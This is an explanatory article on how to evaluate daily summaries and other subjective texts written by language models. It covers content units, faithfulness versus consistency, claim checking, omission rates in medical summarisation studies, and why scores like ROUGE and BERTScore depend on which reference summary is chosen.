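# Evaluating Daily Summaries and Other Subjective Texts Written by Language Models

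## What a daily summary is and why several can be equally good

A daily summary is a short text that condenses one day's messages, news, notes or records for a reader who has no time to read them all. This material is the summary's *source*. Secretaries, editors and duty officers have long written daily summaries. Language models, which are programs that learn to generate text from very large amounts of it, now write them too.

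Such a summary is hard to judge because two competent people who summarise the same day will pick different things and phrase them differently, so there is no single correct version to check it against. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, describes the same problem with open-ended requests to language models in general, where two answers can differ in wording and both be correct, while a third reads smoothly but contains a subtle factual error.

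Several companies now offer automatic daily summaries. Google describes *Daily Brief*, a feature of its Gemini assistant, as a text generated each morning from the user's email, calendar and earlier chats with Gemini. According to Google's help page, the "Top of mind" section covers items that need action soon, and "Looking ahead" covers longer-term goals and suggested next steps. In its launch announcement, *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), Google said that the brief ranks items by the user's goals and that users can steer it with a thumbs up or down. At first, only paying subscribers in the United States could use it. In September 2026 Google began to extend it to Americans without a subscription, as Gangwar reported in *Google finally brings Gemini Daily Brief to free users* (2026). The workplace messaging service Slack offers a recap that is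 closer to a team's logbook. Each morning, it summarizes what the user missed the day before in a chosen set of channels and links to the sources. After a longer absence, it covers all the missed days.

### What the writer has to decide

*Automatic summarising* (Sparck Jones, 1998) defines a summary as a reduction of a source text that selects or generalises what is important in it. This definition depends mostly on what counts as important, and much of the paper explains why nobody can decide that without knowing the circumstances.

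Some of the circumstances that shape a summary concern its source. Sparck Jones distinguished material designed as a whole, such as a book, from pieces written independently, such as a series of wire reports about one event. A day's messages are the second kind. They repeat one another, and later ones can make earlier ones out of date. If a morning message announces a release and an afternoon message postpones it, the writer has to choose between reporting only the postponement and reporting the change of plan.

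After choosing the content, the writer has to order it. A summary that keeps the messages in the order they arrived may leave the most urgent item until last. The writer can instead group items by topic or rank them by urgency, but either choice loses the sequence of events.

The wording of a summary affects how much it tells the reader, as well as its style. Sparck Jones distinguished an indicative summary, which only names a topic the source covers, from an informative one, which reports what the source contains on that topic. "There was a discussion of the login page" is indicative. A sentence stating who wants what on the login page is informative, but longer. The writer also has to decide whether to spell out abbreviations that colleagues use among themselves.

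The right content for a summary depends on its length and its reader. Sparck Jones listed several uses for a summary, including previewing a text, replacing it, refreshing the memory of it and prompting someone to read it. A summary can simply point to the right messages if the reader will open them anyway, but otherwise it needs to give their content. Summaries can also take different forms. A questionnaire in *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) let respondents describe their ideal summary of study material as running text, highlights in the original, tables, diagrams or headed sections, and they could pick more than one.

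Sparck Jones concluded that the general-purpose summary is an illusion, and that it is "impossible to evaluate summaries properly without knowing what they are for". Two reviews of Google's Daily Brief illustrate this. A reviewer for Android Authority tried it for a few days and found that it kept bringing up emails they were deliberately ignoring, such as requests to review sign-ins. Sutrich (2026), in *I finally found a Gemini feature I love*, wrote that the same product had changed his mornings. The reviewers had different inboxes, so their verdicts don't show how two people would judge the same text. Still, a reminder about a sign-in request can be accurate and clear but useless to someone who has already decided to ignore it.

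Good summaries differ partly because they serve different purposes. A manager and an engineer, for example, may need different texts. It is harder to explain why good summaries differ when two writers have the same reader in mind. Sparck Jones expected room for judgement even then, because people write summaries for future use and cannot know exactly what the reader will do with them. She thought a careful analysis of the source and purpose narrows the options but still leaves more than one.

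### A constructed example

This example is invented and small enough to check by hand. A software team's messages from one day contain ten pieces of information that a summary could include or leave out. Each piece is a *content unit*, a term from *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007), which compared summaries by units of meaning no longer than a clause so that differences in phrasing would not matter.

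Three people who know the team and its readers each write an *expert summary* (A, B and C). One language model summarises the same day four times with the same prompt (the written instruction to the model). Each attempt is a *run*, and the runs are M1 to M4. Every summary has room for five units.

| Content unit | A | B | C | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Release postponed | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
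| 2. Payment bug found | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3. A large customer threatens to leave | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ |
| 4. New colleague starts Monday | | | ✓ | | | | |
| 5. Budget approved | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 6. Office closed Friday | | | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 7. Database moved | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 8. Dispute over the login page | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| 9. Security review booked | | ✓ | | | | ✓ | |
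| 10. Thanks for weekend work | | | | | | | |

The ticks record only content. M1 and M2 contain the same five units, but they may present them in a different order and in different sentences.

An expert summary becomes a *reference summary* when an evaluator chooses it as the standard for an automatic score. Nothing in the text itself makes it the reference. An evaluator who chooses A also decides that B and C will lose marks for differing from it.

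### Different choices, orders and words

It is hard to call any of the three experts wrong. All three report the postponed release and the customer who threatens to leave. A also includes the payment bug, the budget and the database move, which are mostly things that have changed since yesterday. B adds the payment bug, the dispute over the login page and the security review, which somebody still has to deal with. C includes the new colleague, the budget and the dispute but leaves out the payment bug, which will strike some readers as odd. Perhaps C assumes that the people who must fix the bug already know about it. How good a reason that is depends on who else will read the summary.

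In an example from Nenkova and colleagues, two content units matter most, four others tie for the next place, and a summary has room for four. The best possible summary contains the top two and any two of the next four, so there are six equally good summaries, all with different content. The count depends on how one ranks the units. Nenkova and colleagues rank them by how many human writers included each one, which assumes that the writers are equally capable. Ties do not depend on that method, and they are likely whenever a day contains several events of middling importance and the summary cannot hold them all.

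The order of a summary's sentences can vary just as much. In *Inferring Strategies for Sentence Ordering in Multidocument News Summarization*, Barzilay, Elhadad and McKeown (2011) took ten sets of news articles and picked out the sentences that the articles in each set had in common, nearly nine per set on average. They removed connectives and other words that would have revealed the original order. Ten people then each arranged the sentences of every set into a readable text, producing 100 arrangements. Almost all were different, and only two of the ten sets contained any identical arrangements. The participants were satisfied with their work, and the researchers judged all 100 arrangements valid, so the differences are hard to explain as mistakes, although the evidence would be stronger if outsiders had judged the arrangements.

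Summaries can also express the same content in different words. Nenkova and colleagues give an example from six human summaries of an industrial espionage case involving José Ignacio López, a manager who moved from General Motors to Volkswagen. One writer has "he left GM for VW", another mentions the alleged recruitment of GM's procurement chief, and a third begins with his hiring by VW as a production director. The sentences share few words, but all convey that López left one company for the other. Some writers also date the move to March 1993, which counts as a separate content unit because a summary can include the move without the date. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), a study in which crowd workers summarised news articles, likewise found that people describe similar content in their own ways. In the software team's case, "the release is postponed" and "we are shipping later than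 planned" would get the same tick in the table.

### Many good answers, and many more bad ones

Although several orders can be equally good, not every order is acceptable. Barzilay and colleagues asked 50 people to each put the same eight sentences in order. Eight sentences allow 40,320 different orders. If any order would do, the 50 people should have produced close to 50 different ones, but they produced 21. People might well accept other orders that nobody wrote, so 21 is not a count of all the acceptable ones, but the result suggests that readable orders are a very small part of the possible ones. In the ten-set experiment, too, sentences on the same topic tended to stay together across the arrangements, whatever their order within the group.

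To test how poor ordering affects readers, the same researchers took ten badly ordered automatic summaries and rearranged the sentences by hand, without adding or removing anything. Readers found only one of the ten originals fully comprehensible, compared with five of the rearranged versions. The evidence is weak, with two participants, one reader per text and a reported p-value of 0.07 (above the usual threshold of 0.05), but the difference is in the expected direction. The interviews may be more useful to an evaluator, because they showed that readers who could not make sense of a badly ordered text tended to blame the choice of content, even where the content was fine. A low overall mark therefore does not show which of the writer's decisions was wrong.

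The choice of content has similar limits. A summary of the team's day could cover the new colleague, the budget, the office closure, the security review and the thanks for weekend work. Every statement in it could be true and elegantly written, but a team leader who relied on it would not find out that the release had slipped or that a large customer was about to leave. The same summary might serve the building manager quite well. Whether this selection is good therefore depends on the reader, whereas a summary that wrongly claims the team shipped the release is bad for both of them.

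### Two meanings of "consistency"

Summarisation researchers call that last failure a lack of "consistency", meaning agreement between a summary and its source. They also use "consistency" for agreement between a model's repeated outputs.

The factual sense of consistency is common in work on rating summaries. In *SummEval* (2020), crowd workers and experts rated summaries of news articles for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. A written list of criteria is called a *rubric*. Language models can also score or compare texts, and a model used this way is called a *judge model*. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) includes an instruction for judge models to score consistency from 1 to 5, defining it as "the factual alignment between the summary and the summarized source". Under that definition, every statement in the summary has to follow from the source. *MQAG* (2023) equates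 consistency with what other researchers call faithfulness, and does not use the looser standard that accepts true facts from outside the source.

*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, uses "consistency" to mean stability. Its consistency metrics measure whether a model gives similar outputs for inputs with the same meaning, and whether it behaves stably when its word choice is partly random. Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026), in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, also ask how consistent a model's repeated summaries of one document are, although they use "factual consistency" elsewhere in the paper.

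Other papers also mix these meanings of "consistency". *Rating Roulette* (2025) is about the self-inconsistency of judge models, meaning their disagreement with themselves, but in one of its test collections, summaries that misreport the source are labeled "inconsistent". In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025) first say that human-written summaries lack consistency because they vary so much, then use the word for factual agreement with the source. They found that all the models they tested wrote consistent summaries in this second sense, though a hurried reader could think the models write much the same summary every time. The experiment could not have shown that, because they set the models' temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero.

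*Faithfulness* is the extent to which the source supports the claims in a summary. *Consistency* is how similar a model's summaries are when it summarises the same source repeatedly. Neither guarantees the other. If all four runs in the example included the unsupported claim that the team had shipped the release, the model would be perfectly consistent on that point but unfaithful every time. If the runs instead selected different units and reported each of them correctly, the model would be faithful but not very consistent.

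*Diversity* is how much the summaries in a set differ from each other, and its meaning depends on the set. The set may be summaries from several runs of a model on one source, or summaries by several writers or several models. It may also be one model's summaries of different days, in which case low diversity can be a bad sign. A model that writes nearly the same summary for Tuesday and Wednesday has probably missed something, unless the team's two days really were that similar.

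## Separate factual errors from matters of judgement

The first step in evaluating a daily summary is to write a *brief*, a few lines that name the summary's reader, purpose and length and list any content it must contain. The evaluator should write the brief before reading any of the summaries, which might otherwise influence the standard. For the software team in the example, the reader might be a team leader who was away all day and has to decide what to deal with first tomorrow. The summary has room for five content units and must report any change to a promised date and any customer who threatens to leave.

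The required content consists of general rules because nobody knows in advance what will happen on a given day. The list should also be short, since a summary with room for five required units can't include eight.

### Sorting the complaints

An evaluator who has a brief can sort every complaint about a summary into three classes. A *factual error* is a statement that the source contradicts or does not support. A *missing required unit* is something the brief demands and the source contains, but the summary leaves out. A *matter of judgement* is a choice that competent writers disagree about.

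Suppose the team leader complains that M1 never mentions the customer who threatens to leave. The brief requires this, so M1 has a real fault, and so do M2 and M3. M4 and the three experts report both the postponed release and the customer, which is all the brief asks for. The team leader also objects that M1 spends a line on the office closure and that C leaves out the payment bug. Under this brief, both are matters of judgement. The team leader may want to add a rule about bugs this serious from tomorrow, but it would be unfair to mark C down under that rule today.

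Complaints about judgement are still useful, but one person's opinion does not settle them. An evaluator can ask several experts to summarise the same day and weight each point by how many experts included it.

Some omissions are hard to classify. Suppose the finance department approved the budget on condition that the release goes out this month, and a summary says only "budget approved". *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way of detecting omissions, treats a lost condition as a gap in a summary that may otherwise be factually supported. For a daily summary it seems safer to call this a factual error, because the team leader would take the approval to be unconditional, which the source doesn't support.

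### Checking a summary claim by claim

To find factual errors, the evaluator splits the summary into individual claims and looks in the source for a passage relevant to each. The evaluator then marks each claim as supported by the source, contradicted by it or absent from it, and counts the claims in each category.

An invented sentence from M2 is "The release has moved to Tuesday because of a payment bug, which the team has now fixed." Three of the day's messages are relevant to it. At 10:05 a developer reports that the payment page charges some customers twice. At 11:30 the product manager writes that the release will go out on Tuesday instead of Thursday. At 16:40 the developer writes that the bug is still there and work on it will continue tomorrow.

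| Claim | Passage | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The team has postponed the release | 11:30 | Supported |
| The new date is Tuesday | 11:30 | Supported |
| There is a payment bug | 10:05 | Supported |
| The bug is the reason for the postponement | None | Absent |
| The team has fixed the bug | 16:40 | Contradicted |

The source supports three of the five claims, or 60%. M2 still gets ticks for the postponed release and the payment bug, so an evaluator who looked only at the ticks would miss M2's error about the bug.

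Each step can go wrong. Splitting the sentence carelessly would produce "the team has postponed the release" and "there is a payment bug", which are both true, and lose the unsupported "because". *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses whole sentences when searching hospital notes for content missing from summaries, partly because a model that breaks notes into small facts can drop or alter details. The evaluator also has to search the whole day for the passage rather than stop at the first match, because a 9:00 message confirming Thursday's release would seem to support a claim that the 11:30 message contradicts.

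Marking is difficult when a claim depends on knowledge from outside the source. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a model's summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Only someone who knows that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket can confirm this. When the source neither implied nor contradicted a sentence, the study's annotators therefore checked whether the source and reliable outside knowledge together supported it. About 9% of the 2,044 sentences they examined needed such knowledge, while about 15% contradicted the source or had no support anywhere.

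In the team's case, a summary might name the customer when the messages say only "our biggest account". The brief should settle whether writers may add such details, with the same rule for experts and models. Otherwise the evaluator may treat the same detail as an error in a model's summary but as background knowledge in an expert's. Human writers often add information that isn't in the source. Gilhuly and Shahzad cite a manual review of English-language BBC summaries, which found that 37% contained information that a reader could not infer from the article.

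Reading a whole summary and giving one verdict is quicker, but people who judge this way overlook errors. In principle, one false sentence makes a summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether people apply that rule, using four collections of summaries in which each summary had a single human verdict. Five language models judged the same summaries sentence by sentence. On two of the collections, the human verdicts followed the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than the one-false-sentence rule for all five models. On the other two, this was true for only three of the five.

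Zhang and colleagues also looked at summaries that people had passed as faithful although all five models had flagged the same sentence. An annotator checked 78 such sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The sample is small and had only one annotator, but the result fits the idea that people forgive an error in a text that is mostly right. People could easily pass M2's sentence for the same reason. The evaluator should therefore list the contradicted claims as well as giving the percentage, because a team leader who sees only "60% supported" won't know that the bug is still there.

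### How often models make these errors

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) used similar classes for errors in summaries of medical records. The researchers drew 100 emergency visits at random from a San Francisco hospital's records and had two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo, summarise the doctor's note for each. Two trainee emergency doctors checked every summary. They counted an *inaccuracy* where the summary contradicted the note, a *hallucination* where it added information that was not in the note, and an *omission* where it left out something they considered relevant.

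GPT-4's summaries were free of error in 33% of cases, contained inaccuracies in 10%, hallucinations in 42% and omissions in 47%. The last three figures overlap because one summary can have several kinds of error. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse on all four measures, and only 10% of its summaries were free of error.

Of GPT-4's 48 listed hallucinations, 15 filled in words that the hospital had removed from the notes to protect patients' privacy, a problem that ordinary notes would not pose. Another seven added routine-sounding advice on when to return to the emergency department that the doctor had not written. Two of the inaccuracies presented an interim plan as the final one. A careless summary of the team's day could make the same mistake by reporting a release date that was set in the morning and later changed.

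The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and Williams and colleagues noted that newer ones had already come out. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) tested ten later models, including GPT 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, on invented patient records. When the models summarised a whole patient record, every model's hallucination rate stayed below 1%, but the summaries left out between 45% and 62% of the key findings on a list. These rates are per finding, not per summary, so they don't measure how much models have improved since the emergency-department study. They suggest that hallucination has become rare in this kind of task, while omission remains common, or at least easy to count.

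Commercial products still make factual errors. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three AI scribes, programs that turn a medical consultation into a written note, and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. Two of the products had described physical examinations after telephone calls. Omissions made up only 23% of the failures, compared with 54% to 86% in the earlier audits used for comparison.

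Published rates vary even more widely than this. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites hallucination rates for medical summaries from 1–2% up to 42%, and omission rates from 3–4% up to 47%. Part of the gap comes from what was counted. The low figures come from a study that counted sentences, while the high ones, from Williams and colleagues, are shares of summaries with at least one error. If 2% of a model's sentences are wrong and each summary has 20 sentences, about 33% of its summaries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰), assuming that errors occur independently.

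The rule for what counts as support matters at least as much. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to check notes written from 100 medical consultations. When instructed to reject anything that nobody had said explicitly, the judge found a mean hallucination rate of 35%. The rate fell to 9%, close to the human annotators' 10%, when the judge was given medical reference material and allowed to accept reasonable clinical inferences. The similar rates don't show that the judge and the annotators rejected the same claims. The researchers work for Augnito, a vendor in this field, which benefits from the lower figure.

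Fox and colleagues measured the effect of the review instruction by giving a model the same 1,295 suspected errors twice and changing only that instruction. The model upheld 9.3% of them under a strict instruction to reject any suspicion it could defensibly refute, and 79.0% under a lenient one. A doctor on the research team looked at nine suspected errors that the strict review had rejected and considered all nine genuine, so the strict standard was not simply more accurate. Anyone who reports an error rate for daily summaries should print the review instruction next to it.

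### Claims that careful readers dispute

Even with a clear rule, careful people will disagree about some claims. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines such disagreement in summaries of short stories. The title refers to the film *Inception*, which ends before the audience can see whether a spinning top will fall. Some viewers would accept a summary that says the top is about to fall, and others would call it unsupported.

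Annotators can disagree even about faithfulness, which looks like the objective part of the evaluation. Three annotators judged whether each claim in a summary was faithful to its story. They all agreed on 76% of the claims in summaries by graduate students and 73% of the claims in summaries by language models. The difference was not statistically significant, though with only 108 human-written claims the study could have missed a modest one. Some of the disagreement must come from annotators' mistakes. It can't be blamed on models alone, because human-written claims divided the annotators about as often.

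Subbiah and colleagues sorted the causes of ambiguity into four types:

- The summary uses a word whose meaning only partly matches the story's.
- It assumes a small detail that the story never states.
- It skips a step in the chain of causes.
- It states outright something that the story only implies or deliberately leaves open.

Loose wording was the most common type, and stating what the story leaves open was the rarest. Colleagues' messages, unlike stories, are seldom ambiguous on purpose, so the disputed share may well be smaller for daily summaries. But most of the causes that the study found could occur there too. For instance, if the customer wrote that it was "reviewing its options", readers could reasonably disagree on whether it threatened to leave.

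Subbiah and colleagues had a language model rewrite the claims to show the reason for a dispute. If the model finds no problem with a claim, it repeats it unchanged. Otherwise it rewords the claim so that the source clearly supports it, and explains the changes. In one example, a summary says that aliens abducted a character, but the story mentions only strange figures. The rewrite uses the story's description, so comparing the two versions shows that the dispute is about the word "aliens".

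The same method works on M2's claim that the bug is the reason for the postponement. One checker may mark it absent because no message gives a reason. Another may find the connection obvious because the postponement came less than 90 minutes after the bug report. A rewrite could say, "The team found a payment bug and later postponed the release." Both checkers can accept this, so they disagree only about the cause. The evaluator can then ask the product manager for the reason or record the claim as disputed. If it stays disputed, the source supports between 60% and 80% of M2's sentence, depending on the reading. The claim that the team has fixed the bug is wrong either way.

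In the study, rewriting raised the share of claims on which all three annotators agreed from 36% to 57%, so they still disagreed on more than 40% of the rewritten claims. The 36% figure is low because the test covered only claims that the model chose to rewrite. A majority of annotators judged 20% of the original claims faithful, compared with 89% of the rewritten ones. The model evidently corrected plain errors as well as ambiguities, so an evaluator cannot assume that every claim it rewrote was open to dispute.

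### Who decides that something is missing

A claim check cannot find omissions because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* points out, an omitted fact leaves no passage in the summary to verify. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reprints the instructions for an automatic faithfulness check in production use, which tell the model that information missing from a note is not an error and must not be flagged. This is reasonable if somebody checks for omissions separately.

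As Lin and colleagues explain, that separate check requires deciding that a piece of content belongs in the summary and establishing that it is missing. The second decision is usually easier. In the example, each summary has room for five of the ten units, so all seven summaries, including the experts', leave out five. If every absent unit counted as an error, all seven would look equally bad. Counting only the units that the brief requires gives M1, M2 and M3 one omission each, and M4 and the experts none.

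Evaluators who ignore the length limit can end up with implausibly high error counts. Bedi and colleagues had a model label each source sentence as important or not, using a human-written summary as a guide, and then check whether the model-written summary covered it. In one collection, the source had ten times as many sentences as the summary, and the model labelled 61% of the source sentences as important but missing. A summary of that length could hardly include them all, so counting each omission as an error amounts to asking for a longer summary.

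Researchers have tried several ways of deciding what belongs in a summary. Williams and colleagues left the decision to reviewers, but the prompt given to the models did not list any required content. The models could therefore be faulted for omitting content that the prompt had not requested. Lin and colleagues used past practice instead, training a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences from the notes a clinician would carry over into the summary. This avoids asking a reviewer each time, but if clinicians have always left out something that patients needed, a system trained on their summaries will not report it as missing.

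Scoring summaries against a fixed list of key findings, such as the one Park and colleagues derived from medical teaching material, gives the same result every time. But when seven physicians wrote summaries for some of the same patients, they averaged only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best model reached 0.55 on the full set. It seems more likely that the list contains much that physicians would not put in a summary, or that the scoring did not suit the way they write, than that they left out nearly everything that matters. A model's high omission rate against such a list is therefore weak evidence that a reader would miss anything.

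Experts do not fully agree on omissions either. Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians mark omissions independently and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 means that both marked exactly the same ones. Agreement was 0.85 for summaries of hospital stays and 0.72 for notes on single consultations. The count also depends on how the clinicians' opinions are combined. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians review up to ten suspected omissions per summary and counted an omission as confirmed if at least one of them agreed. On average, 5.6 per summary were confirmed. Requiring both clinicians to agree might have lowered that number.

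The reader of a daily summary, or whoever is responsible if the reader misses something, should decide which omissions count as errors. They should write these rules into the brief before anyone sees the summaries, and can revise them once tests with readers show which omissions do harm. Some cases will still be doubtful. Suppose the brief says to include any customer who threatens to leave, and a customer writes only that it is "reviewing its options". Two people who know the account should decide separately whether the rule applies. If they disagree, leaving the customer out of that day's summary was a matter of judgement.

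## Why scoring against one correct summary fails

A claim check catches errors and a brief sets the required content, but they often don't settle which of two summaries is better. Experts B and C, for example, both report everything the brief requires. An evaluator who wants a single number for every summary may therefore ask one expert to write the correct version and score the other summaries by how well they match it.

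Exams measure *accuracy*, the share of answers that match an answer key. A key is fair when each question has one right answer and whoever wrote the key knows it. Candidates who know the subject will then give the same answers and get full marks, and any answer that differs from the key is a mistake.

Even questions that look factual can fail to meet these conditions. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) tests how well systems find information in patients' records. Of 100 sampled questions, 87 had at least one additional valid interpretation, such as one limited to a particular period or clinical concern. A system that followed one of these interpretations could lose marks for a correct answer. The question "What mattered today?" is much more open to interpretation than any of those 100.

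### The winner changes with the key

In the software team's example, any of the three expert summaries could serve as the key. The table shows how many units, out of five, each of the other summaries recovers.

| Key | A | B | C | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3 | – | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

With A as the key, M1 recovers four of the five units, or 80%, more than experts B and C, who recover three each. With B or C as the key, M1 recovers only two, fewer than either of the other experts. The summaries are the same in every row, but M1 does well in the first because A's summary and the model's both emphasise things that have changed since yesterday, such as the budget and the database. An evaluator who happened to ask A for the key would conclude that the model writes better summaries than two people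 who know the team.

M1 scores 80% even though it leaves out the customer that the brief requires, while B and C include the customer and score 60%. M2 also scores 80%, despite its false claim about the payment bug.

In this example, no expert scores more than 60% against another. A competent person can therefore expect to score up to 60%, and a higher score mostly reflects resemblance to whoever wrote the key. M4 gets full marks in the first row because it happens to contain the same five units as A.

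The choice of answer key can change scores even in a task with much less room for judgement. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, studied a test collection in which people had marked personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts in six languages. Two annotators had labelled the texts separately, and 2,628 of the texts also had an official key and a fresh set of labels by an expert reviewer. The researchers scored each annotator's work against both. Switching from the official key to the reviewer's labels lowered the first annotator's score by 4.95 points out of 100 and the second's by 2.00. In Hindi, the first annotator led by 3.97 points under the official key but trailed by 1.30 under the reviewer's labels. The 1.30-point difference could be chance, but the change in the gap was too large to be.

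The cause was an undocumented default. When the annotators disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the official key almost always kept the first annotator's labels, so the key was partly a copy of one of the outputs it was supposed to measure. A reference for a daily summary could easily have the same problem if the expert who writes it starts from a model's draft.

### Scores that count shared words

In the example, a person gave each tick after deciding that two phrases meant the same thing. ROUGE, an automatic score, counts shared words instead. According to *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a history of how researchers evaluate computer-written text, ROUGE was effectively the standard for summarisation papers by 2010.

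ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. The number of shared words divided by the length of the reference is the *recall*. Divided by the length of the new summary, it is the *precision*. The F1 score combines the two:

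F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Scoring by word overlap can rank a summary that contradicts the reference above one that means the same thing. Suppose the reference is "The release is postponed" and the model writes "We are shipping later than planned". The sentences have no words in common, so precision, recall and ROUGE-1 are all 0. If the model instead writes "The release is not postponed", its five words include all four from the reference, so recall is 4/4, precision is 4/5 and ROUGE-1 is 0.89.

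ROUGE-1 also ignores word order, so "The bug delayed the release" and "The release delayed the bug" score 1 because they contain the same words. ROUGE-L takes order into account and gives 0.6, since the longest series of words they share in the same order, "the delayed the", covers three of the five words. Whole summaries rarely produce such extreme scores, because two texts about the same day will share names and common words even when their claims differ.

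BLEU and METEOR are related scores from machine translation. BLEU also counts shared word sequences but is based on precision, with a penalty for texts that are too short. METEOR counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches.

### Scores that compare meanings

BERTScore goes further and gives partial credit for similar words. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, used a language model to turn each word, or piece of a word, into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, with a maximum of 1. For each word in the reference, the method finds the most similar word in the new text and averages these best matches:

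recall = (1/k) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here x₁ to xₖ are the embeddings of the reference's words and the yⱼ are those of the new text. Precision is the same average over the words of the new text, and F1 combines the two as before. If the four words of "The release is postponed" had best matches of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 (invented figures) in "We are shipping later than planned", recall would be their average, 0.8, whereas ROUGE-1 gives 0.

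In an example from the BERTScore paper, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU and METEOR both score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". Across the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, BERTScore agreed with human ratings better than existing scores did. But those tasks leave less freedom than summarising, because a translator has to convey everything in the sentence, while someone writing a summary first has to decide what to leave out. BERTScore can detect that two sentences report the same postponement, but it cannot credit a different and equally sensible choice of content.

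### What happens when the reference changes

*References Matter* (2025) measured how strongly scores of this kind depend on who wrote the reference. It used three collections in which several people had summarised each text:

- *SummEval* has 100 news articles with eleven summaries each, one that was published with the article and ten by crowd workers.
- GUMSum supplied 48 texts from 12 genres, with five summaries each.
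- DUC2004 has 489 news texts, most with four summaries of at most 75 characters.

The researchers first scored each human summary against the other human summaries of the same text. If ROUGE measured quality, these scores should have been high, but the average ROUGE-L was 28.5 out of 100 on SummEval, 27.5 on GUMSum and 24.9 on DUC2004. Scores also varied widely within a single text. On SummEval, the best-scoring and worst-scoring human summaries of an article were about 35 ROUGE-1 points apart on average, compared with less than 20 points between the outputs of different models. The two ranges are not strictly comparable because the sets of references differed, but the gap between two models' summaries could evidently be smaller than the gap between summaries by two competent people.

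An evaluator usually wants to know which model is better, and averaging over many texts might cancel out such differences. To test this, the researchers picked one human reference per text at random, ranked the models by their average scores, and repeated this 100 times. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

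| Score | SummEval articles, 20 models | GUMSum texts, 4 models | DUC2004 texts, 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

BLEURT, in the last row, is a language model trained on human ratings to score a text against a reference. The first column is the most informative because it covers 20 models, which form 190 pairs. ROUGE-1's tau of 0.51 there means that using a different set of references would reverse the order of about a quarter of the pairs, or roughly 47. With BLEURT, it would reverse about 13. The other columns are much less certain because they cover only four models each, which form six pairs. The researchers suspect that the rankings on DUC2004 were so stable because the summaries had to be extremely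 short.

An earlier study, *Multi-Narrative Semantic Overlap Task* (2022), found much the same for summaries of what several news accounts have in common. The researchers had four references for each case and checked whether outputs that scored well against one also scored well against another. The correlations averaged between 0.33 and 0.38 for the three kinds of ROUGE, even though the researchers took the most favourable of three models for each pair of references.

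### Agreement with human ratings

A score that depends on the reference could still be useful if it matched readers' judgments. *SummEval* compared how three experts and several automatic metrics ranked 16 models from 2017 to 2019. The experts rated the models' outputs from 1 to 5, and the metrics used all eleven references. For relevance, meaning the choice of important content, Kendall's tau between the expert and automatic rankings was 0.41 for ROUGE-1, 0.24 for ROUGE-L and 0.43 for BERTScore. For coherence, all three were between 0.07 and 0.25.

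ROUGE-1 did better on faithfulness, with a tau of 0.53. According to the study, this is because most of these models copied heavily from the article, so a summary with many matching words was also likely to be accurate. ROUGE-1 is therefore little help with current models, which rephrase much more. BERTScore's tau for faithfulness was only 0.04.

For *References Matter*, three master's students in computational linguistics rated newer summaries of the GUMSum texts, four by language models and five by people, without knowing who had written them. The automatic scores for individual summaries correlated weakly or not at all with these ratings. Adding references improved the scores' agreement with human ratings on the SummEval articles, but made no difference or slightly lowered it on GUMSum.

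The students' ratings also cast doubt on using the human text as the standard. Claude 3.5 equalled or beat the human average on all four criteria, with 4.75 against 4.54 for coherence and 4.26 against 4.22 for relevance. The other three models scored above the human average on some criteria and below it on others. These differences are small, but lowering a model's score whenever it departs from the human text makes sense only if every departure makes the summary worse. GPT-4o had the highest ROUGE-1 score of the four models on these texts, yet the students gave it the lowest marks for coherence and relevance and chose its summary as the best less often than any other model's.

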